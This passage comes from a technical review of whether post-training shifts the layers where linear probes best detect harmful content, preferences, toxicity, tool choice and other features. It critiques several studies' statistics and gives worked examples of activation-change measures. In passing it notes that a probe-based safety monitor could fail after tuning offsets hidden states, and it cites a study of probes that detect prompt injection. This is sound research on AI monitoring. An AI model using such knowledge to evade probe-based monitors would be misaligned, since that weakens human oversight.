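If the two models had the same underlying trend, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in twelve, so the evidence for a shift is suggestive but well short of conclusive.

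This version of the test assumes two independent groups, but both Qwen trends share a variable, depth. The software package *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), which compares correlations, treats those that share a variable as a separate case. Tests for that case also use the correlation between the two accuracy curves, which is −0.36 here. One of them, by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin, gives a p-value of about 0.14.

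Another reasonable method is more favourable to Uehara and colleagues. It tests whether the gap between the tuned and base scores (tuned minus base, the last column of the first table) grows with depth. The rank correlation is 0.68, with a p-value of about 0.045. Reasonable tests of the same nine pairs of numbers therefore give p-values ranging from just below 0.05 to well above it.

All of them depend heavily on layer 30. Without it, the p-value is about 0.29 for the difference between the two trends and about 0.15 for the trend in the gap. Layer 30 is also the only layer tested that isn't a multiple of four. The models' 32 layers are arranged in eight groups of four. The first three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text and takes less compute than the ordinary attention used in the fourth. Every layer in the sweep except layer 30 therefore comes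 straight after an attention step. Both models have this layout, so it does not explain why layer 30 is the tuned model's best and the base model's second worst, but it is a good reason to probe every layer.

### Why nine layers are not nine samples

The tests above treat each layer as independent evidence, but the layers are not independent. The hidden state at layer 32 is the hidden state at layer 28 plus four updates, so a classifier will find much of the same information at both. If both layers are scored on the same test texts, an unusually easy set of texts would also raise both scores.

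Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate the consequence with ten patients, each measured before and after treatment. With ten data points, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at 5%. Pooling the two measurements into 20 points lowers that threshold to 0.44, although there are still only ten patients. The same problem applies to layers. If the nine layers carried only as much information as six independent ones, the p-value for the difference in trends would rise from 0.08 to about 0.22.

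Probing more layers would give a better picture of this pair of models, but it would not show what tuning does in general, because the study includes only one base model and its tuned version.

### The base model has no clear peak

The base model reaches its best score, 0.956, at both layer 4 and layer 20. The tuned model peaks at layer 30, so the peak moved later by 26 or 10 layers, depending on which base-model layer is used.

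Small errors could also change which layer appears to be the base model's peak. Layers 24 and 28 both score 0.951, half a point below layer 20, the best layer. If each score carried a random error with a standard deviation of one point, layer 28 would beat layer 20 in about 36% of reruns. The tuned model's late peak is more certain. With errors of the same size, layer 32 would beat layer 30 about 18% of the time, but both layers are near the output.

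The real errors are probably larger than one point. The tuned model's accuracy falls from 0.949 at layer 20 to 0.910 at layer 24, then rises to 0.964 at layer 28. It would be strange for harmful content to become harder to detect and then, four layers later, easier than before. The number of test texts is unlikely to explain these jumps. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the full dataset has 1,743 harmful test rows for privacy violations alone, and with as many safe rows the sampling error would be about 0.3 points.

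How the classifiers were fitted is a more likely source. At layers 4, 16 and 24, where the tuned model does worst, the classifiers wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of safe texts but missed only 2% to 6% of harmful ones. At layer 30 they wrongly flagged 0.5%. Such lopsided errors can come from limits set too tightly, even when the harmful and safe texts are well separated. A score that does not depend on the limit, such as the AUC, would show whether the information is harder to read at those layers.

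The centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy, avoids having to choose a peak. It is 19.5 for the tuned model and 19.3 for the base model, and a flat curve over the same nine layers would also give 19.3. Subtracting the 50% that guessing would score changes the values to 19.7 and 19.3. Either way, the shift is less than half a layer out of 32. The measure is not very sensitive when every layer scores above 90%, so it cannot rule out an improvement in the last few layers. Safety information remains in the early layers, since the tuned model's classifiers already score 0.952 at layer 8, a quarter of the way through.

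### Where the base model falls behind

At layer 32 the base model trails the tuned one by 3 points in the sweep. Uehara and colleagues give results for each kind of harm at this layer, from separate runs in which the planes did not start at random. Instead, the starting directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Twelve kinds of harm have a score for both models:

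| Kind of harm | Tuned | Base | Tuned minus base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 0.957 | 0.966 | −0.9 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 0.959 | 0.967 | −0.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.962 | 0.966 | −0.4 |
| Drugs and weapons | 0.990 | 0.987 | +0.3 |
| Financial crime | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.3 |
| Misinformation | 0.949 | 0.940 | +0.9 |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 0.963 | 0.806 | +15.7 |
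| Privacy violation | 0.984 | 0.934 | +5.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.975 | 0.894 | +8.1 |
| Terrorism | 0.964 | 0.900 | +6.4 |
| Violence | 0.972 | 0.845 | +12.7 |

For the first seven kinds of harmful content, the two models score within a point of each other. The whole deficit comes from the last five, and unethical behaviour and violence contribute the most. A general move of safety information towards the output should raise late-layer scores for every kind, which these results do not show.

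The split also follows alphabetical order, which is odd. BeaverTails lists its categories alphabetically, and the table keeps that order. The base model does as well as the tuned one from child abuse to misinformation, and worse on every later category with results for both models. It also scores only 0.924 on sexual content, a later category with no result for the tuned model. Runs that started from a simpler clustering of the harmful texts show the same break, with base deficits of 4 to 15 points after misinformation and none above 0.1 points before it. There is no obvious reason for tuning to help with violence and terrorism but not with child abuse or weapons. The set-up may have changed partway through the list of runs, which would produce this pattern. Rerunning the last six categories would test this with little compute.

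Results from another classifier also suggest that layer 32 of the base model holds more information about harm than these scores indicate. Uehara and colleagues replaced the planes with cones, which enclose a bundle of directions. With one training schedule, a cone classifier scored only 0.535 on drug abuse in the base model. With a better schedule, they report at least 0.93 for every kind of harm, using the same layer of the same model. If so, the planes' score of 0.806 for unethical behaviour reflects the classifier more than the hidden states. But they also report that cones beat planes by 4.7 points on unethical behaviour in the base model, which would raise the score only to about 0.85 and is hard to reconcile with 0.93.

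Uehara and colleagues do not break down the other layers of the 9B pair by kind of harm, so it is unclear whether the same few categories also account for the base model's lower average at layer 30, the layer that matters most for the trend.

### Tokens, templates and random starts

When the classifier runs alongside a model as it writes an answer, it reads the hidden state of the latest token. Uehara and colleagues do not state which token they used for training, whether they wrapped the texts in a chat template, or how many random seeds they ran. They report one accuracy for each layer, without an uncertainty interval.

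With a template, the last token may be the control token that closes the assistant's turn. Post-training teaches a model what to do at that token, so reading it instead of the answer's final full stop could change the curve in the tuned model's late layers and affect this comparison.

In other respects the 9B pair is well chosen. Qwen names Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the base of the tuned model, so the checkpoints match. The template is also less foreign to this base model than to most, because Qwen trained the control tokens in advance to make later fine-tuning easier. It is unclear, however, whether the base model had any instruction tuning. Qwen describes it as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", and a user has asked Qwen about this on the model's discussion page. If it did have instruction tuning, the gap between the two checkpoints would understate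 the effect of post-training.

Uehara and colleagues' descriptions of the runs behind the layer sweep also contradict each other if read literally. In the section on layer selection, they say that the classifiers started from random directions, and they report results for layer 32 of both 9B models. In the next section, they say that random-start data are unavailable for Qwen3.5-9B at layer 32. They may mean only that they never tried different numbers of planes from random starts, but the origin of the 9B scores is uncertain.

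Some texts may also appear in both the training and test data, and a classifier could score well on those by remembering them. BeaverTails has 333,963 annotated rows but only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because several crowdworkers judged each pair. In one experiment, Uehara and colleagues trained a single classifier for all 14 kinds of harm on 268,370 rows and tested it on 29,414. Those numbers are exactly twice the counts of safe rows in the dataset's training and test parts, so the experiment appears to have used all 148,892 safe rows. Many of these rows must repeat a text, because there are more of them than there are distinct pairs in the whole dataset.

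The scores are surprisingly high for labels of this quality. Two crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe only 81.68% of the time. If each row's label came from one worker, even a classifier that always gave the majority view would be right at most about 90% of the time, yet the single classifiers scored 94.0% to 95.6%. Either the labels are cleaner than the agreement rate implies or something else is raising the scores. Such inflation would affect both models, and it would push every layer towards 100%, making a real difference between layers harder to see.

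### What a sound paired comparison needs

A better version of this experiment would probe every layer of a tuned model and its documented base, using the same tokens and the hidden state at the same position for both. The chat template could itself move the curve, so researchers should run both models with and without it. If a shift appears only when the two models receive different formats, the format is the more likely cause.

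The easiest improvement is to refit each classifier with, say, ten random seeds, which would show whether the dip at layer 24 is real. To put intervals on the peak layer and the shift, researchers can resample the test texts with replacement a thousand times, each time recomputing both curves and recording each model's peak layer and centre of mass. The middle 95% of the differences between the two models is the interval for the shift. The resampling should treat all rows that share a text as one unit, and no text should appear in both training and test data. Because the base model's curve is so flat, the interval on its peak would probably cover most of the network.

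*DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models trained on hazardous material before safety training with models that went straight to safety training, and measures how much hazardous content a probe can recover at each layer. It reports three runs for each model size, 95% intervals at each layer, and a range of relative depths (0.45 to 0.90) over which the two kinds of model differ. The peak layer was near the midpoint for the 4-billion-parameter model and later for the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the range is a more useful summary than a single peak.

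A classifier that uses only the words in a text is a useful baseline. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes one for detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material an AI agent reads. It fits a logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs, without using the model's hidden states. Such a baseline might do well on BeaverTails, because violent or sexual content often has distinctive vocabulary. That would explain why the base model's classifiers already score 0.956 at layer 4, and it would make the sweep weak evidence of where a model works out that something is harmful.

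The same study chose its probe layer by a fixed rule before looking at the test data. The middle layer was best for three of its six models. For Qwen3.5, the best layers were early, and the middle layer's AUC was 0.08 lower. The harmful-content study used a different feature and different data, so both results can be true, but this one is a reason not to assume that late layers are the best place to monitor a Qwen3.5 model.

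Finally, the comparison needs several pairs of models, because the claim is about the effect of post-training across models. Even a simple count of how many peaks move in each direction would then be informative. If post-training had no consistent effect, the peak would be as likely to move earlier as later in each pair. Five shifts out of five in the same direction would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six out of six would give 0.03.

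## Other features probed before and after post-training

Researchers have compared models before and after post-training on five features besides harmful content: which of two answers a rater prefers, how toxic a text is, which software tool a request calls for, which words have similar meanings, and how people's brains respond to a film. None of the five consistently moves towards the output as harmful content does, which is evidence against a general shift. Post-training often changed how accurate the probes were, but much less often changed which layer they did best at.

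### Preference between two answers

Most of the paired peak layers come from *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which further trained three small open models with six preference methods: PPO, DPO, GRPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. SimPO resembles DPO but omits the frozen reference copy of the model that DPO uses to limit drift. ORPO adds a preference penalty to ordinary supervised tuning, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of ranked pairs.

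The starting models, which Sinha and colleagues call "base", are the public instruction-tuned releases, so the comparison shows what extra preference training does to models that already follow instructions. That training was also light. It made one pass through the data and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers rated by an AI model. For each pair, the probe works on the difference between two hidden states:

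$$\Delta x = x_c - x_r$$

Here $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the states at the last tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. A logistic regression learns to label $\Delta x$ as 1 and $-\Delta x$ as 0. The paper's appendix instead places the probe at the last token of the prompt. That cannot be right for two answers to the same prompt, because a prompt's hidden states do not depend on the text after it and the difference would always be zero.

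These are the peak layers, with the probe's accuracy in brackets. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and the other two models have 36.

| Extra training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (0.766) | 11 (0.844) | 24 (0.890) |
| PPO | 18 (0.766) | 11 (0.847) | 22 (0.890) |
| SimPO | 18 (0.766) | 11 (0.846) | 24 (0.891) |
| DPO | 18 (0.767) | 13 (0.803) | 20 (0.847) |
| ORPO | 18 (0.769) | 25 (0.786) | 22 (0.854) |
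| GRPO | 19 (0.818) | 13 (0.946) | 20 (0.948) |
| KTO | 22 (0.922) | 24 (0.958) | 25 (0.970) |

Of the 18 comparisons, the peak moved later in six, earlier in eight and did not move in four. This count may overstate the later shifts. Sinha and colleagues also list the best probe layers alongside a follow-up analysis, and six of the 18 differ from those above, by up to three layers. In that list, KTO's peak is at layer 19 in SmolLM3 and layer 24 in Qwen3, the same as before the extra training. Using that list, the peak moved later in four comparisons, all in Llama, earlier in ten and did not move in four.

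Only two of the shifts are large. KTO moved Llama's peak from layer 11 to layer 24, and ORPO moved it to layer 25, so the relative depth went from 0.39 to nearly 0.9. Sinha and colleagues describe probe curves with two humps in all three model families, and a jump this large fits a small change in the heights of the humps better than a gradual move through the network. ORPO also badly damaged the Llama model, whose score on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers graded out of 10 by another model, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. KTO left the score nearly unchanged at 6.31.

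The changes in probe accuracy are clearer. KTO raised it by 8 to 16 percentage points and GRPO by 5 to 10. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen3 and made no difference in SmolLM3. Accuracy after PPO and SimPO stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's in all three families, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for 10,000 pairs. Higher probe accuracy did not lead to better answers. KTO's MT-Bench scores were slightly below the starting model's in all three families, while DPO's score on Llama rose a little although its probe accuracy fell.

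Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's gain to its loss aversion, which penalises a bad answer more than it rewards a good one. But they gave good and bad answers the same weight, 1.0, so their runs did not include this asymmetry. KTO's gain may instead come from easier probe texts. They took the pairs for each probe from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, and only KTO used a version with separately labelled answers. GRPO's gain is harder to explain this way, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and scored the same as the starting model.

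All the accuracies may also be too high. Each pair enters the data twice, as $\Delta x$ and as $-\Delta x$, and a linear probe that gets one copy right will almost always get the other right. Sinha and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the other four. They do not say whether they kept both copies in the same fold. If they assigned copies to folds at random, about four in five test items had their negated copy in the training data.

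Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe the hidden states of two models with one shared list of features, to find out why readability changed. They conclude that DPO rotates the two models' shared features and that ORPO weakens them. However, 94% to 97% of the features in each crosscoder no longer responded to the data by the end of training. The crosscoders for KTO and ORPO on Llama, the two cases with a large shift, explained only 71% and 69% of the variation in the starting model's hidden states, below the 75% minimum that Sinha and colleagues had set.

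### Toxicity

The toxicity comparisons do include true base models. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues studied base and tuned versions of OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 22,000 short passages and had it write 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the passages and continuations for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and profanity.

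Linear probes then predicted these scores from the hidden states. The probes did not read a single token. Waldis and colleagues averaged the states over all tokens of the prompt, or over all tokens of the continuation, and measured each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the real scores. The highest correlations in the base models were:

| Hidden states from | Toxicity to predict | Highest correlation |
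|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The curves peaked in the first third of the layers, much earlier than the probe curves for most other features, and then declined. Averaging over tokens probably contributes to this, because an average includes every offensive word from the first layer onwards. The differences between kinds of toxicity support this explanation. Sexually explicit content, which single words often reveal, peaked earlier than attacks on a person's identity, which depend more on context and peaked around layer 7. Waldis and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who projected hidden states onto the vocabulary and located toxicity in the upper layers.

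Late layers also gave noisier results. Across 20 probes with different seeds and data splits, the correlation varied by ±0.006 at layer 1 and ±0.038 at layer 23, though the average correlation was similar at both layers. A late peak is therefore harder to locate precisely than an early one.

Instruction tuning mainly affected the upper layers, where probes on the tuned models predicted the toxicity of the prompt better and the toxicity of the continuation worse. The difference was largest for threats and insults. Waldis and colleagues report averages over the six pairs, not a peak layer for each model. The base models peak in the first third of their layers, where the two versions hardly differ, so a modest rise in the upper layers would flatten the curve without moving its peak.

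Part of the drop for continuations may come from a change in the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.62 to 0.33 for toxic prompts and from 0.25 to 0.09 for the others. A correlation tends to shrink when one of the variables varies less, so a probe could do worse on a less toxic model even if the model represented toxicity just as clearly.

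Waldis and colleagues also examined versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 that other researchers had trained with DPO to write less toxic text. Probes lost accuracy in every layer, especially the upper ones. They also got worse at predicting the number of words in the prompt, which is unrelated to toxicity. DPO's effect on preference probes in Llama and Qwen3 may likewise reflect a general change in the hidden states. A loss of accuracy that grows with depth would, if anything, move the peak earlier.

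Skipping one early layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, in the base version of OLMo raised toxicity by about 2 points out of 100 on average, and skipping layer 7 raised it by 6 points. This suggests that the model uses the information in these layers to avoid toxic text, although skipping a layer may also disrupt much else. The test was not repeated on a tuned model, so it is unclear whether tuning changes which layers matter.

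### Tool choice

AI agents call tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing the tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether the right tool can be identified from the hidden states before the model writes anything. For each tool, they averaged the states at the last prompt token over a few example requests, then assigned each new request to the tool whose average was closest. This method serves the same purpose as a probe but needs no fitted weights.

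The requests below come from BFCL, a public test of function calling. The readout uses the last layer.

| Model | Writes the right tool: base | Tuned | Readout finds the right tool: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 92% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 95% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 90% | 82% | 53% |

After tuning, models that had almost never written the right tool nearly always did. But the readout gained only 5 points in Gemma 3 12B, stayed about level in Gemma 3 4B and fell by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The base models evidently had the information but did not use it. That information may be just the topic of the request, since a small text encoder given only the request found the right tool 81% of the time.

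The two versions in this table also received different formats, a bare prompt for the base models and a chat template for the tuned ones. Wu and colleagues ran one comparison with the same bare format for both, using 150 requests and Gemma 3 4B:

| Layer (of 34, counting from 0) | Base | Tuned | Base, read with the tuned model's averages | Tuned, read with the base model's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
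| 17 | 60% | 68% | 55% | 53% |
| 22 | 55% | 62% | 51% | 52% |
| 33 (last) | 57% | 55% | 31% | 52% |

Layer 17 was the best of the three in both versions, so there is no sign of a later peak. Three layers give only a coarse picture, and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 8-point gain at layer 17 could be partly chance. The last two columns show that the two models store the tool in much the same format halfway through the network. At the last layer, the tuned model's averages lose almost half of their accuracy when applied to the base model, which suggests that tuning changed the format close to the output.

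A separate experiment appears to show a shift to later layers after post-training. Wu and colleagues took the request "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and, at each layer in turn, replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from a greeting. They measured how much this changed the score of the model's original first choice. The effect was largest at layer 25 of 26 in tuned Gemma 3 1B and at layer 15 in its base version.

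This ten-layer difference is weak evidence of a shift. The base model hardly calls tools, and at layer 25 the swap changed its score by 0.6, compared with 7.4 in the tuned model. Each figure comes from a single pair of requests, and when Wu and colleagues reran some models on other hardware, the layer with the largest effect moved by up to two layers. Patching sweeps at the last token, like this one, also favour the end of the network, and in 11 of the 12 tuned models the largest effect came in the last 11% of the layers. Wu and colleagues say that this maximum does not show where the model chooses the tool.

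For the other base models, the effect was measured only at the tuned version's best layer. The tuned models responded 3 to 12 times as strongly there, but choosing the layer that suits them best probably understates the base models' response. A different test on tuned models pointed to much earlier layers. Adding the difference between two tools' average hidden states to a hidden state can switch the model's call from one tool to the other. This beat simply boosting the target tool's name by the widest margin at 52% to 69% of depth. Without the same test on base models, we can't tell whether tuning moved those layers.

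### Similar words

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states directly, without the labelled examples that linear probes and averages need. Its data contain 2,539 groups of three words. For each group, at least 17 people judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. A layer's choice is the word whose hidden state points in the direction more similar to the third word's, and the layer's score is the share of its choices that match the majority of people. Individual people match the majority 82% of the time.

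The paper covers 14 base models and their tuned versions. These are the scores at each model's best layer:

| Family | Pairs | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Minitron | 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.79 and 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| OpenELM | 4 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.81 |

Tuning helped most where the base model did badly. Afterwards every model scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

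The shape of the curve varied by family. In base OpenELM-1.1B the score rose fairly steadily until the last third of the network, while the curve for base Gemma 2 2B had two humps. Tuning considerably flattened the humps in the Gemma 2 models. Linhardt and colleagues plot the curves without listing the peak layers, though the position of the peak would mean little in a nearly flat curve.

The format differed here too. The tuned models received each word inside the user's turn of a chat template, while the base models received the word alone, after an opening marker if the model uses one. Qwen 2.5 doesn't, so a single-token word is the first token of the input. The first token's vector becomes extremely long in many models, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found, so it might reflect the token's position more than the word. That could explain why Qwen's base models score so low and why a template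 helps them so much. Putting the same neutral text before every word, in both the base and tuned models, would be an easy way to test this.

### Brain prediction

Brain prediction measures how well a model's hidden states predict recorded brain activity. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) used scans of four people watching films. They gave the same clips to models that process video and text, and fitted a linear regression from the models' hidden states to the activity at each point of the brain. They divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by an estimate of how well other people's scans predict the same activity.

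Two comparisons are between versions of the same model family with and without instruction tuning, one for InternVL-8B and the other for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. Both use the prompt "Describe the video". The tuned version predicted brain activity better at every layer in both families. In InternVL, the average gain was 0.093 in the early layers, 0.096 in the middle layers and 0.110 in the late layers.

Oota and colleagues interpret this as a stronger gain in the middle and late layers, and note that the improvement centres around layer 15 of 29. An even gain across all layers would also centre on layer 14 or 15, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1. The largest gain, 0.140, was at layer 1, and the correlation between gain and depth was 0.34 (p ≈ 0.07). Tuning therefore raised the whole curve, slightly more in the later layers. They give no peak layer for either version.

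It is also unclear which model served as the untuned Qwen. Among models without instruction tuning, the paper lists Qwen-2.5-Omni, a related model that also handles audio, but no untuned Qwen-2.5-VL.

A second analysis of the Qwen models used 13 different instructions about the same videos, such as "Caption the video in a short sentence." In the untuned model, the correlation between how similar two instructions were in wording and how similar their hidden states were rose from 0.69 at layer 5 to 0.78 at layer 25. In the tuned model, it rose from 0.08 to 0.14, so wording had much less influence on the hidden states after tuning.

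### Tokens and prompts

Changing only the prompt can move the best layer. When Oota and colleagues gave the tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B ordinary instructions, its early layers best predicted activity in the brain's sensory areas, and its deepest layers best predicted activity in some language areas. When they replaced the instruction with a string of hash signs, early layers did best across most of the cortex. The weights were the same in both runs, so giving a chat template only to the tuned model could cause a similar shift in a comparison with the base model.

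The probed text can also differ between models. Oota and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens each model wrote in response to the video. A tuned model probably writes a better description, which could predict brain activity better at every layer, regardless of the model's internal organisation.

The same problem affects some of the toxicity results. The tuned models' continuations carried more information about the prompt's toxicity, but Waldis and colleagues report that these models often wrote stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". If a model writes such phrases mostly after toxic prompts, a probe can detect the prompt's toxicity from the wording of the reply. The harmful-content sweep avoided this by giving both versions the same ready-made answers, and toxicity experiments could do the same.

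If the effect is real, post-training may move information along the text as well as through the layers. A tuned model might carry a judgement about the prompt further into its reply, and a probe that reads only the last prompt token would miss this. To separate the two kinds of movement, researchers would need to probe every layer at several positions in the same text, before and after tuning.

### Later, unchanged, earlier or not comparable

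The table groups the comparisons by how the peak layer changed. A move of three layers or fewer counts as no change, because the two sets of best layers in Sinha and colleagues' paper differ by up to three. In every preference row, the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

| Result | Feature and models | Peak layer before and after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Preference, Llama-3.2-3B with KTO | 11 to 24 | 0.844 to 0.958 |
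| Later | Preference, Llama-3.2-3B with ORPO | 11 to 25 | 0.844 to 0.786, and the model's answers collapsed |
| Unchanged | Preference, 14 other combinations of model and method | Moves of 0 to 3 layers in either direction | Between −4 and +16 points |
| Unchanged | Tool choice, Gemma 3 4B | 17 in both, out of three layers tested | 60% to 68% |
| Earlier | Preference, Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 24 to 20 | 0.890 to 0.948 |
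| Earlier | Preference, Qwen3-4B with DPO | 24 to 20, or to 22 in the second list | 0.890 to 0.847 |
| Not comparable | Toxicity, six pairs | Not reported for each pair | Changes mainly in the upper layers |
| Not comparable | Swapping a tool request for a greeting, Gemma 3 1B | 15 to 25 | The base model hardly responds to the swap |
| Not comparable | Word similarity, 14 pairs | Not listed, and the formats differ | Between −1 and +19 points |
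| Not comparable | Brain prediction, two pairs | Not reported | Gains at every layer |

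## Where post-training changes weights and activations

Researchers can also compare a base model with its tuned version without training probes, by measuring how much each layer's weights or hidden states changed. On most of these measures, supervised tuning changes the last layers most. However, the layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most for performance, and a large change in a layer does not show that any feature has moved there.

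### Four measures of change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use four common measures. Weight distance is the simplest. For the weight matrices $W$ of layer $\ell$, it is

$$\Delta W_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{W}\lVert W_{t} - W_{b}\rVert_F^2}$$

where $b$ stands for the base model and $t$ for the tuned one, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Zhao and colleagues include only the attention matrices, so their figure leaves out changes to the MLPs. Weight distance does not depend on any input text, which means that it also counts changes that real inputs rarely bring into play.

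The other three measures come from running the same $N$ texts through both models. Let $b_i$ and $t_i$ be the base and tuned models' hidden states for text $i$ at one layer, averaged over its tokens. Cosine similarity is $b_i \cdot t_i$ divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 if the two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean shift is the distance between the average of $b_i$ and the average of $t_i$ over the $N$ texts.

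Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the texts relative to one another. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average state from every state and puts the dot products of all pairs of texts into an $N \times N$ table. If $\tilde K_b$ and $\tilde K_t$ are the two tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b \tilde K_t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_t^2)}}$$

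The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the tables, and the denominator scales this sum to between 0 and 1. CKA stays at 1 if tuning only rotates all the states together, shifts them by the same vector or stretches them by the same factor.

Hidden states are running sums over layers, so those of the base and tuned models would tend to differ more with depth even if tuning changed every layer equally. Weight distance does not accumulate across layers.

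### An offset that leaves the feature in place

Suppose that the hidden states at one layer contain just two numbers, and that tuning adds the vector (4, 0) to every state:

| Text | Harmful? | Base state | Tuned state | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | 0.96 |
| B | Yes | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 0.75 |
| C | No | (−1, −2) | (3, −2) | 0.12 |
| D | No | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | −0.60 |

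The average cosine similarity is 0.31 and the mean shift is 4, so by these measures the layer has changed a great deal. A probe on the base model separates the texts perfectly by labeling a text harmful when its two numbers add up to more than 0. On the tuned model, the same probe would label all four texts harmful, but a refitted probe with a threshold of 4 labels them all correctly.

More generally, if a probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and tuning adds a constant vector $c$ to every state, changing the intercept to $b - w \cdot c$ gives exactly the same outputs. The probe curve would not move, although a safety monitor that kept its old probe could fail. CKA between the original and tuned states is exactly 1, because subtracting the average state removes the offset. An offset or a rotation might also explain why the tool averages that Wu and colleagues computed on tuned Gemma 3 4B lost almost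 half their accuracy on the base model's last layer.

CKA can also mislead in the opposite way, by staying high when a feature is lost. Suppose the base model's states vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and only the second carries the feature. If tuning erased only the second direction, a probe's accuracy would fall from perfect to chance, but CKA would be 0.99995. Even if the second direction had a variance of 20, erasing it would leave CKA at 0.98. A high CKA therefore shows that the dominant directions have survived, but it is much weaker evidence about features that account for little of the variance.

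### Late changes after supervised tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared base and tuned releases of OLMo2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. They chose these families because both have releases that went through supervised tuning but not preference optimisation. In the 64-layer 32B model, CKA between the two versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56, then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer.

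Mean shift rises much more steeply. Zhao and colleagues report that it is below 1 in most layers and climbs to more than 12 within the last five. They present this as a result for the 32B model but refer to 40 layers, so it may come from a smaller model. Part of the rise could reflect longer vectors, since the same proportional change produces a larger distance when vectors are longer. In both versions, the largest singular value of the hidden states, a measure of their overall size, exceeds 500 in roughly the last fifth of the network.

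Zhao and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly the number of directions along which the texts differ. It rises after the first layer, stays level through the middle and collapses in about the last 20% of layers. The curves for the base and tuned models have the same shape. If tuning had moved the final stage of processing to a different depth, the collapse should start at a different layer in the tuned model, but they describe no such change.

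Their layer-wise "probing" does not show that a feature moved either. It uses each layer's output to predict the next token directly, so it is a lens readout rather than a test for a labelled property such as harmfulness. In the 32B model, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, rose above 0.60 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and fell to 0.52 at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues link this late rise to task adaptation, but they do not compare the base and tuned versions when discussing it, and next-token predictions usually form late in base models too.

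The weight distances come from models fine-tuned for the study on a separate dataset, so they do not describe the released tuned versions. In the 13B model, the distance rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Layers with larger weight changes also had lower cosine similarity ($r = -0.79$). Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate across layers, so this is weak evidence that larger weight changes cause lower similarity.

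Swapping layers between the two versions is a better test of cause. When Zhao and colleagues swapped a fifth of the layers at a time in the 13B model, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.001 for the first fifth and 0.002 for the last, and rose by 0.003 for middle layers. They call these changes marginal. On 1,000 questions, the sample size in some of their other analyses, 0.003 is three answers. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which supervised tuning may hardly affect. IFEval, a set of instruction-following prompts, would be a better test, but it was not among the six datasets in the swap experiment. Swapping only the late MLPs would also be more precise than swapping whole layers.

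### Late changes after reinforcement learning

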